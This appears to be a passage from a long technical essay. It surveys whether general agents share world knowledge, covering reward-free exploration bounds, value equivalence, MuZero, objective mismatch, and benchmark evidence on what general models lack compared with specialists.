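The theorem supports the shared-competence claim for agents that can reach a wide range of goals. If two agents meet the standard with δ = 0.1 and n = 500 in the same environment, the estimates recovered from their choices for a transition with probability 0.5 can differ by at most 0.07, however differently the agents were built. An agent's range depends on what it can do when given a goal, whatever it wants for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer that could carry out any of these tasks for a large enough payment would have the same knowledge as an agent that wanted cures and could carry out the same tasks.

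Richens and colleagues' theorem does not apply to an agent that can pursue only one goal. A machine that makes paperclips from delivered wire may need to know nothing about mines, and some models keep only the information that one goal requires. But a single final goal can lead to many different problems, and *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes conditions under which an agent facing many problems must keep a real model. The agent receives some information early and must store as little of it as possible, before later information determines which problem it has to solve. If the possible problems are varied enough, the least it can store while still choosing perfectly is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the state of the system. A paperclip maximizer that might have to prospect for ore, negotiate with a shipping company or repair a furnace would be in roughly this position.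 How much it must know then depends on how varied its subgoals are, which Richens and colleagues' theorem leaves open.

The theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not how the agent uses that information. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof does not establish that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain the same information, but somebody would have to work out the probabilities from it before using it to predict anything.

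The size of K relative to the other costs is also unknown. Even with an accurate world model, an agent may have to plan separately for each goal, as at the junction. For example, a beginner who knows the rules of chess can predict exactly which position follows any move, but still plays badly.

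## How much more experience does it take to prepare for every goal?

The theorems about general agents show that such agents know how their world works, but they don't show how much experience it takes to learn this. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) set out to quantify how much longer an agent must explore if it doesn't yet know its goal.

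### Exploring without a goal

In this setting, the agent first explores an unfamiliar environment and records the results of its actions, without receiving any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must use those records to find a good policy, without acting in the environment again. The reward function can be anything, including one that someone designed to exploit gaps in the records.

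The problem has S states and A actions. The agent explores in episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon, and each episode starts afresh. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an episode is at most H. The agent succeeds if its policy's expected total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most ε. With high probability, it must succeed for all reward functions at once.

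Experience here means the number of exploration episodes, because everything the agent learns about the environment comes from them. We compare the number of episodes an agent needs to prepare for every goal with the number it needs when it knows its goal from the start. The comparison doesn't include the computation for planning.

For practice, Jin and colleagues' agent sets itself the goal of reaching each state at each step of the episode, and it learns policies that do so as often as possible. It then follows randomly chosen policies from this set and counts how often each action leads to each next state. It uses the counts to estimate transition probabilities, which it can use in an ordinary planning method such as value iteration.

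The agent can neglect states that are almost impossible to reach, since no step gives a reward above 1. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, that state hardly affects the expected total reward. But if a goal's reward for that state were a million times its reward for any other, the agent would need a far smaller ε, and the experience required grows with 1/ε². Learning about rare events, such as the flood at the dam, therefore still takes a lot of experience.

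### The extra factor of S

Jin and colleagues proved that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for every goal and that every method needs at least about H²S²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, closed this gap for worlds where the transition probabilities can change from step to step. The minimum in these worlds is H³S²A/ε², which an earlier algorithm achieves up to constant and logarithmic factors. For a single goal known in advance, the minimum is H³SA/ε².

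The ratio between the two is S. In a world with 1,000 states, preparing for every goal can therefore take about 1,000 times as much data as preparing for one. This is a worst-case figure, and the omitted constants and logarithms could change it considerably.

Longer episodes do not explain the difference. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) studied worlds where the transition probabilities stay fixed and an episode's total reward is at most 1. They found that about S²A/ε² episodes are enough for every goal, and that the episode length H appears only in a logarithm. One known goal takes about SA/ε² episodes, so the ratio is again S.

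The extra factor comes from having to estimate many probabilities instead of one average. Suppose an action can lead to any of 1,000 places, all about equally likely, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If its goal gives a reward of 1 in half of the places and 0 in the others, the agent only needs to know how often the action earns the reward. The success rate over 10,000 tries is typically off by about 0.005, regardless of the number of places.

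An agent without a goal has to estimate 1,000 probabilities, each from about ten visits. By chance, some places will come up 13 times and others 7. These errors largely cancel out for most goals, but someone could choose a goal that rewards only the places that came up too often. The agent would then overrate the action by about 0.125, which is 25 times the earlier error. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of tries, so reducing this one to 0.005 would take about 600 times as many tries.

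Jin and colleagues prove the lower bound using a world made of such lotteries. The agent can move through a branching tree to any of many states, and each action in those states leads to one of many final places with nearly equal probabilities. An agent that must be ready for every goal has to learn all these probabilities accurately.

Such an agent doesn't need an unusual way of exploring. In *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* by Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), the agent goes wherever its estimates could be most wrong, and stops when the possible error is small enough. The method is a variant of one that Fiechter proposed in 1994 for learning a single goal. The formula for how much experience it needs contains the sum log(1/δ) + S, where δ is the permitted chance of failure and S is the number of states. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3, so with 1,000 states almost the whole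 sum comes from S, the term added by having to prepare for every goal.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this extra exploration as work done once, in advance, that later tasks share. An agent that learned each goal from scratch would have used as much data after about S goals. With 1,000 states, preparing for every goal would start to save data at about the thousandth goal.

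### A list of goals

Few agents need to be ready for every conceivable goal. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) studied an agent that explores without seeing rewards and then faces N goals fixed in advance. They proved that about log(N)H⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough. If the agent instead ran a standard learning algorithm separately for each goal, it would need N times as much data as for one goal.

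Their algorithm starts by giving every action the highest possible score, then lowers an action's score as the agent tries it. The agent always takes the action with the highest score, which leads it to the parts of the world it knows least. After exploring, the agent adds each goal's rewards to the same record of its experience and learns a policy for that goal.

The experience needed grows slowly with the number of goals because the chance of a serious error on any one goal falls exponentially as data increases. Each time the number of goals doubles, a fixed amount of extra experience keeps the overall risk the same. The extra experience therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of goals. Going from one goal to a million takes about 20 doublings, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14.

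The same reasoning explains the factor of S. If each of 1,000 states can be wanted or unwanted, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible goals, which is 1,000 doublings. Jin and colleagues' lower bound relies on a number of goals that is exponential in S.

| The agent must be ready for | Episodes needed, roughly | Relative cost with 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| One goal known in advance | SA/ε² | 1 |
| A million listed goals | log(N) × SA/ε² | 14 |
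| Every goal | S²A/ε² | 1,000 |

The table leaves out constants, horizon terms and other logarithms. The full formula adds log(N) to one of those logarithms, which is present even for a single goal, so preparing for a list of N goals takes even less extra experience, relative to a single goal, than the table suggests. With 10 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1, a 5 percent chance of failure and any unstated constant set to 1, that logarithm is about 44, and a million goals raise the bound by only about a third.

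The horizon term is less favorable, since H⁵ is 100 times H³ when H = 10. Ridel and Cohen reduce it to H³ for lists of moderate length, but their bound has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε, which is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/(SH), or 1/10,000 in this example. It is therefore still unclear how little experience a list can require at ordinary levels of accuracy.

The amount of experience needed also depends on how the agent learns what its goals are. In Zhang, Ma and Singla's setting, the agent sees only samples of each goal's rewards, in the situations it has recorded. They prove that the experience needed must then grow with log(N), so no fixed amount is enough for an unlimited number of goals. If the agent instead receives each reward function in full, it only has to learn about the world, and it needs at most S times as much experience as it would for a single goal.

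These results support the shared-competence claim more strongly than you might expect from the factor of 1,000. The claim doesn't require one agent to be ready for every goal. Here, a million agents with different goals could learn from a single record that none of their goals had influenced. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea by having all tasks share one round of exploration before any of them receives a reward.

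An agent with only one goal may also lose little by building a general model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that first estimate a model of the environment and then plan with it can use data as efficiently as possible for a given goal, even when data is very scarce. Standard versions of Q-learning, which learns the values of actions without a model, need more data in some conditions. However, a model estimated for one goal may be too inaccurate for some others.

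All these comparisons concern the hardest cases. If everything a goal requires is in a small part of the world, an agent that knows the goal can ignore the rest and learn much faster than the bounds imply.

### Worlds with few regularities to learn

The bounds in S treat each state as unrelated to the others, so an agent that has learned what happens in one field knows nothing about the next. In many real settings, experience in one place helps predict what happens in another. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple version of this called a linear Markov decision process. A list of d known features describes each combination of state and action. The probability of each next state is a weighted sum of these features, and so is the reward. The agent has to learn the weights for the next states.

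For example, suppose a farm has two possible treatments for thousands of fields, and each field is a known mixture of five types of soil. A field that is 40 percent clay and 60 percent sand responds 40 percent like clay and 60 percent like sand. The agent only has to learn what each treatment does to each type of soil, so d is 10 however many fields there are.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that about d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for every goal of this kind, and that in the worst case, even an agent that knows its one goal needs at least d²H²/ε². Because neither bound contains S and both contain d², they conclude that learning without a goal is "no harder". That conclusion doesn't account for the horizon H. The bounds differ by a factor of H³, which is 1,000 at H = 10, though Wagenmaker and colleagues expect better proofs to close this gap.

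Structure removes the gap in two ways. First, it reduces the experience needed to prepare for every goal. For a given goal and step, d numbers are enough to describe how valuable each action is, so the agent has to guard against errors in d directions instead of S. Second, even with structure, a single goal can require as much experience as all of them. The lower bound starts from a problem where the agent can choose any direction on a d-dimensional sphere, and the best direction depends on d unknown numbers. Small errors in each number add up, so even an agent with one goal has to learn all d numbers accurately.

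Linearity reduces the experience needed to prepare for every goal only when few features describe the world. Any world with a finite list of states and actions counts as linear if each combination of state and action has its own feature, which makes d equal to SA. In such a world, preparing for every goal still takes more experience than preparing for one, by a factor of S. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the formulas for preparing for every goal give a figure about 1,000 times smaller if 10 features describe the world than if every state is unrelated to the rest.

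### When the agent must find the regularities itself

Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that the agent already knows which features matter. On a real farm, it might have to discover that soil type affects the harvest but the color of the gate does not. In *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL*, Chen, Modi and colleagues (2022) give the agent a broad set of candidate functions, not necessarily linear, for predicting value. They prove that the agent can prepare for many goals with a manageable amount of data under two main conditions. The set must be rich enough to express how value carries back from one step to the step before, and new situations can surprise an agent only a limited number of times if its predictions fit everything it has seen.

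Chen, Modi and colleagues also describe worlds where simple features exist but an agent that doesn't know them needs an exponential amount of experience. It needs this much whether or not it knows its goal, so the difficulty of finding the right features doesn't come from preparing for every goal.

Another kind of structure is smoothness, where similar actions in similar situations have similar results. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploration without a goal in such worlds. For one common family of smooth functions, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε to the power 2 + m/ν, where m is the number of dimensions and ν measures smoothness. This rate matches the known minimum for one-step problems with a single reward function, so reducing the allowed error ε increases the experience needed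 at the same rate in both cases.

The amount of data needed can grow steeply as ε shrinks. With two dimensions and ν = 2, halving ε takes 8 times as much data. With 20 dimensions and the same smoothness, it takes about 4,000 times as much. Preparing for every goal in a complicated world can therefore take a great deal of data, even if preparing for a single goal would take no less.

For even broader classes of functions, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) notes that existing upper and lower bounds are far apart. Chen, Chi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that sharp results exist only in relatively basic settings. It is therefore still unknown how much experience it takes to prepare a large neural network for every goal.

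An agent needs the least experience to acquire goal-independent knowledge when a few regularities govern many situations and the agent can recognize them. Much of the physical world seems to be like this, since the same mechanics and chemistry apply in a mine, a workshop and a hospital. The agent needs far more experience when it has to learn each case separately. For example, someone who understands locks can use that knowledge on many safes, but has to learn each safe's combination individually.

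## When does a model built for one goal beat a general one?

A general model requires memory as well as experience. An agent has to store what it learns about the world and process it when planning, so an agent with limited memory may do better to keep only what it needs for its goal.

In his 2023 essay *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people could build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. He argues that runtime orthogonality is inefficient because the agent needs a world model, a planner and a reward function that fit together but don't depend on one another.

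One disadvantage of a general agent is the extra computation it requires. Planning afresh at every step takes so much computation that designers usually train a policy or a value function, which stores the results of planning for one reward and may be of little use for another. Some agents, such as those trained by deep Q-learning, also have no separate world model. They learn only the information that affects their own reward, and they can't recover the rest later. A fully flexible agent would have to learn and keep facts that are irrelevant to its present goal, in case they are useful for a later one. Millidge describes a tradeoff curve between general and narrow agents. Its slope could determine whether there will be a few general systems or many specialized ones, but he doesn't estimate it.

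Two specialized agents might have as little in common as the surgeon and the lawyer. This possibility is a problem for the claim of shared competence, but not for the claim of equal efficiency.

### The weather and the valve

Suppose a factory's control system can track only one feature of its surroundings. The weather has a variance of 100 and doesn't affect the system's reward. A valve setting, unrelated to the weather, has a variance of 1. The system must guess this setting, and it loses reward equal to the square of its error. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is also the average squared error of always guessing the mean.

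| The model keeps | Total prediction error | Average loss of reward |
|---|---|---|
| The weather | 1 | 1 |
| The valve setting | 100 | 0 |

A model trained to predict the agent's surroundings represents the weather, which accounts for 99 percent of the variation, but the agent scores no higher than it would by always guessing the average valve setting. Training the model for the goal makes it represent the valve instead, which accounts for only 1 percent of the variation but is enough for a perfect score. That model would be useless if the goal changed to bringing in the laundry before it rained.

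The predictive model serves some goals better than others, because training it to minimize squared error preserves whatever varies most, and that depends on the units. If the instruments recorded the valve in units a twentieth of the size, its variance would be 400 and the same training would keep the valve. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a more realistic case. A small model that learns to predict images may use its capacity on the background and neglect a small moving object that matters for control, because predicting the background correctly reduces the error more.

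### Accurate models that plan badly

Researchers call this problem objective mismatch, a term from *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020). Designers train a model to predict the next state, then use it to earn rewards that played no part in its training. Lambert and colleagues compared accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal. Models that were more accurate on recordings of expert performance tended to earn more reward, but the researchers found no clear trend between reward and accuracy across the whole range of possible situations.

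They also searched for a model that was accurate but performed badly. They took a pole-balancing model that gave a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the measured accuracy improved slightly. Ordinary training may seldom produce such a model, but an accuracy test would not detect it.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Not All Errors Matter*. An agent in a small grid had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers described the situation. Six mattered for the task, such as the position of the key, and six did not, such as a color and the position of a drifting object. The researchers took a perfect model and added errors to one group or the other. Two models whose total errors differed by 1 percent reached the goal in 97 percent and 37 percent of attempts. Across 55 models,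 the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, where −1 would mean that the model with less error always did better. For errors in the six numbers that mattered, the correlation was −0.84.

Wang and colleagues then changed the task so that the color, previously irrelevant, showed which of two exits was safe, and the ranking of the models reversed. It is therefore hard to judge a model without knowing what it is for, and *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes that researchers declare the relevant policies, values and outcomes before they measure accuracy. Identifying what is relevant is difficult, however. Wang and colleagues knew because they had designed the grid, but when they tried to estimate it from a learned model, the results were poor.

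### Getting only the values right

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) works out how much of the truth a model can safely leave out. It defines value equivalence using the Bellman update, which computes a state's value as the expected reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates, even if they differ in every other way.

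Suppose a road leads to a workshop half the time and to a mill the other half, and each place is worth 5 to the agent. A model that always predicts the workshop is wrong half the time, but it gives the correct expected value of 5. A second goal might make the workshop worth 5 and the mill worth 1. The true expected value is then 3, but the simple model still gives 5, so an agent with both goals needs a better model.

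Each new value function adds one such equation for every combination of state and action. In a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a complete model contains 10 million probabilities, and one value function gives 10,000 equations, so about 1,000 independent value functions are enough to rule out every model except the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models shrinks in this way as policies and value functions are added. A model for one goal can be much simpler than the world. Even one goal involves several value functions, though, because the agent's estimates change as its plans improve.

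Grimm and colleagues also tested the idea in small environments, including a four-room maze and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained to get values right generally led to better policies than models trained to predict states. In the maze and a simple catching game, the advantage was greatest when the models had the least capacity.

### How MuZero plans

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, the best-known system of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had a perfect simulator of each board game. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi using a model it learned itself, and it outperformed earlier systems on Atari video games.

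*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how MuZero chooses moves using three learned functions. The first turns the present situation, such as a chess position, into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible move, and outputs a new list and a predicted reward. The third takes any such list and outputs its value and a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each move. To choose a move, MuZero applies the second function repeatedly to explore possible continuations. The policy guides the search toward promising moves, and the value estimates the rewards that would come after the point where the search stops. MuZero then favors the moves that the search tried most often.

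During training, MuZero runs its model several steps along a recorded game and corrects three outputs:

- The predicted reward should match the reward that MuZero actually received.
- The policy should match how often the search tried each move.
- The value should match the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows.

This training doesn't require the lists to describe the board, so they can omit any detail that never affects rewards, values or good moves.

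He et al. found that a model built for one goal can be accurate for only some ways of pursuing that goal. They trained MuZero on three simple games and asked its model to evaluate different ways of playing. The more a way of playing differed from what MuZero had done during training, the less accurate the model's estimates were. These errors limit how much planning can improve on what the agent already does. MuZero's policy reduces the problem by keeping the search close to familiar moves, where the model is more reliable.

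### What a single reward teaches

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) measures how much a model learns about the world from a reward. Four slowly changing quantities and a much more conspicuous distraction determined a series of images. One model had to predict a single fixed combination of the four quantities, as it might for one reward. A simple readout of its internal state recovered only 10 percent of the variation in the four, compared with 77 percent for a model that had to predict them all. When Vakalis increased the number of independent targets from one to four, the number of quantities the model learned also rose from one to four. Giving a single target more weight did not add any.

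The outcome was different in a control task where all four quantities were plainly visible in every image. A model trained only to reproduce the images stored all four, and training it on rewards as well added nothing. Training for a goal changed what the model stored only where general training had left something out.

A model could also be general in its training and specialized in its use. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a plain-language description of the task to select what to keep from each image. This made the model's internal state more informative about the relevant physical quantities and less sensitive to distractions. If the method works for a wide range of tasks, a sentence of instructions could replace much of the goal-specific part of a world model.

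### Specialists and general models in 2026

Chess allows a direct comparison. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several systems each play 32 games against chess engines of varying strength, then estimated the systems' ratings on the scale of Lichess, an online chess site. One system was their own QUEEN, a language model connected to a neural network from the chess program Leela. The rating for that network alone comes from a news report on the research, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

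| Player | Kind of system | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | Chess only | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | Human | 2730 |
| QUEEN | Language model connected to Leela | 2697 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | General | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | General | 2071 |

The Leela network has a 786-point rating lead over Gemini-3.1-Pro, so it should take about 99 percent of the points in a match between them. It has only 240 million parameters. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, the leading general models have about a thousand times as many parameters as QUEEN, which has 4 billion. That makes them more than 10,000 times the size of the Leela network.

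General models have nevertheless improved quickly. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) reported that only one of the language models it tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average Chess.com user. The tests and rating scales differ, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly, but a rating above 2,000 is well above an average player's. Newer general models, such as Gemini 4, may have narrowed the gap further.

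The contrast is sharper in protein folding, where the task is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading chat models by having them write out the coordinates without tools. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they averaged between 0.147 and 0.224, while chains that turned at random averaged 0.138 to 0.149. The specialized program ESMFold scored 0.869 on a set of 334 proteins, and another, OpenDDE, scored 0.938 using related sequences. The chat models were tested on a smaller selection of proteins, but that can't explain so large a difference.

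The same general models are good at other questions about proteins. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) tested them on amino-acid sequences alone. Claude Fable 5.2 identified a correct family for 39 of 45 proteins, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7. In another test, the researchers changed one amino acid at a site that an enzyme needs to work. Fable 5.2 judged only 3 of these 58 altered enzymes to be active, but judged all 58 active when the change was at an unimportant site.

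Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run specialized programs on these tasks, but they cite a benchmark on ranking protein variants. The best of 13 general models beat most specialized programs that use only the sequence, but lost to the best specialized program. The advantage of specialization can therefore range from modest to overwhelming within a single science.

### More capacity and borrowed tools

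One reply to Millidge is that the loss from modeling irrelevant things shrinks as capacity grows. With room for two features, the factory's model would keep both the weather and the valve. If 1,000 features varied more than the valve, a predictive model would need room for 1,001 to keep the valve, while a specialist would need room for one. That is a lot of room for a single goal, but 1,001 specialists, each tracking a different feature, would need just as much in total. Across many goals, the room the large model needs counts toward K, the shared knowledge. Zhu likewise recommends reusable knowledge of objects and physics over a separate model for every task.

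Capacity doesn't guarantee that a model will learn what matters, however. In another of Vakalis's experiments, a hidden coefficient governed how an observation changed from one moment to the next. None of five models learned it, although the data revealed it and the models had enough capacity to learn it. Learning it would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3 percent. When Vakalis added the coefficient as a training target, a model of the same size learned it from the same data. The original models might have learned it with longer training, but a general model can evidently miss a fact that would determine someone's reward if that fact barely improves its predictions.

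Another reply is that a general agent can use a specialist as a tool. Liu and colleagues note that language-model agents already run folding programs and read the results. Such an agent gets the specialist's accuracy, so its own poor score at writing coordinates hardly matters. For tasks that a program can do from start to finish, this answers Millidge's argument very well.

Someone still has to build the tool. The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of chess positions, which are of little use for anything except chess. Once built, such a program can need very little computing power. A modern chess program running on a 1995 computer beat an older one running on a present-day PC, according to GRYOnline.pl's *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena*. A general agent that calls the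 program also needs computing power to run itself.

Combining a specialist's knowledge with the agent's own reasoning takes more work. An early version of QUEEN had a rating of 1782. Without the Leela network, it lost every game and its rating was 514. The same happened to a version that had the network but had not been trained to read it. The finished QUEEN is still rated 290 points below the network inside it.

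Liu and colleagues found similar drawbacks when they connected a folding network to a general language model with 9 billion parameters. The combined system scored 0.808 on the 334 proteins, compared with 0.822 for a version that bypassed the language model. The language model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4 to 70.3 percent after its protein training. The final stage of training took about 11 hours on eight high-end processors and started from networks other researchers had already trained.

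Whether such work is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will use the result. Eleven hours on eight processors is 88 processor-hours. If the tool saved one processor-minute per use, it would take 5,280 uses to save as much computation as went into building it. Building it would waste effort for an agent that needed the shape of one protein, but an agent that had to screen millions would save many times the computation it used. Agents seeking different cures could also share the same folding program, which moves part of the computation from s(g) to K. Time can also rule out building a tool. An agent that must act within the hour can't wait eleven hours, so it has to use its general model or existing tools.

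## Which goals need knowledge that a general world model lacks?

Researchers could build protein-folding programs because they already had measurements of many proteins' shapes. For other goals, the data a specialized tool would need may not exist, or only one person may have it. An agent with such a goal has to gather the knowledge first. The effort of gathering it counts toward s(g), the goal-specific part of the total, if few other goals require the same knowledge.

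To tell whether an agent lacks knowledge or just faces a difficult computation, imagine that it gets an unlimited computer but makes no new observations. It could find a file whose SHA-512 value is zero by trying about 2⁵¹² files, because the procedure is public. It could also find the shortest delivery route through 100 towns from a table of distances. But it couldn't work out what a stranger wants for her birthday.

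| Why the knowledge is missing | Example of a goal | How an agent could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Private: one person has it, and there is no record | Choose a birthday present for a stranger | Ask her, or watch what she chooses |
| Tacit: people have it as a skill they can't fully describe | Make a thin porcelain bowl by hand | Watch potters, then practice |
| Rare: too few documents contain it for a model to learn it | Keep children in a remote district from dropping out of school | Find the documents and read them |
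| Too detailed: a model of limited size has no room for it | Put the 100,000 different tiles of a fallen mosaic back in place | Look at an old photograph |
| Undiscovered: nobody has it yet | Cure a disease that nobody understands | Run experiments |

### Rare facts and fine detail

Language models are a good test of what general training leaves out, because developers train them on a large share of what people have written. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored the answers for accuracy and relevance. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works in a scholarly index, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

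Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of 16 models. It implies that if one topic has a tenth as much literature as another, a model needs about twice as many parameters to recall it equally well. By this formula, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The estimate is rough because the formula explains only 60 percent of the variation in scores. Across all 24 topics, the median correlation between a model's scores and the amount of literature was 0.55, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro it was only 0.02. The contrast between its scores on two topics may therefore exaggerate how much rarity matters for the largest models.

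*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, including the years in which little-known institutions opened. Among 93 models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though reasoning ability per parameter has improved quickly. Li argues this is because a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store a fact like the year a museum opened. Storing the exact year takes about 9 bits if the plausible range is about 500 years. On the hardest tier, the leading models got only 22 to 28 percent right, partly by guessing.

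Li cites estimates that a language model can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The original arrangement of the mosaic's 100,000 tiles takes about 1.5 million bits to record, or 760,000 parameters at two bits each. A model with a trillion parameters could easily store one mosaic, but not every wall, pavement and warehouse shelf in the world at that level of detail. It would more likely store the period's style and usual colors, which help with thousands of mosaics but don't show where each tile goes.

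A model can also learn one version of a rare fact and miss another. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. The facts came from the kind of web pages that developers usually filter out of training data. The three strongest models gave at least one documented answer to 97 or 98 percent of the questions, but the best model gave both answers to only 52.4 percent. This could matter to a historian or lawyer whose goal depends on the less common account.

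Some knowledge that seems to be missing is only hard to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts it tested but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when answering directly. When the models could reason first, the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent. The tested facts were presumably much less obscure than Li's hardest ones. To recall facts like these, an agent needs a little more computation but no new data.

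### Skills that people learn by hand

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The main test was a sequence of three tasks modeled on the production of a virus, and 5.2 percent of the people with language models completed it, compared with 6.6 percent of the others.

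The models may have helped with some steps. When growing cells, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, though this difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show movements that written instructions leave out. But the trial doesn't separate tacit knowledge from other kinds. The models also made mistakes in explicit knowledge, often giving people incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

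Knowledge that experts can't put into words may still be visible in what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o examples of how novice and expert tutors responded to children's mistakes in mathematics. The model wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. Each group of about 90 novices then read one set of guidance and wrote responses to similar mistakes. Those who read the model's steps came closer to the experts' standard than those who read steps experts had described in interviews. GPT-4o also scored the responses, and the researchers compared its scores with those of experienced tutors.

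These tutors worked in writing, so the transcripts recorded almost everything they did. A finished bowl shows much less of what the potter did, such as how hard they pressed on the clay. An agent could film potters at work and practice with a robot arm. It could also practice in simulation, as the humanoid robot did, if the simulated clay behaved enough like real clay. It would need physical equipment and repeated attempts, but it could learn from each failure within minutes.

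### One person's tastes

A general model can predict an individual's answers fairly well from what people usually say. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much personal information improves such predictions. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then used different parts of this information to predict how each person had answered other questions about politics, religion, family and similar subjects.

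| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the group | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, since people don't always give the same answer twice. The interview and surveys closed about 65 percent of the gap between predictions based on demographics and this ceiling. But they didn't improve predictions of what people did in economic games with real money.

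An interview also helps little if it misses what matters for the decision. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI interview 46 adults, who then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. The language model GPT-5 predicted 40.0 percent of the answers with the full transcript and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Always choosing the majority's answer gave 40.7 percent. A second AI model checked the errors and, in 85 percent of cases, found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's actual choice over the alternatives. Better reasoning would not have corrected those errors, because the interviewer had not obtained the necessary information.

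More information doesn't solve this problem either. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies in which language models received each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then predicted new responses, such as whether the person would share a certain article. These models were no more accurate than models given only 14 demographic facts, although they were slightly better at predicting how people differed from one another.

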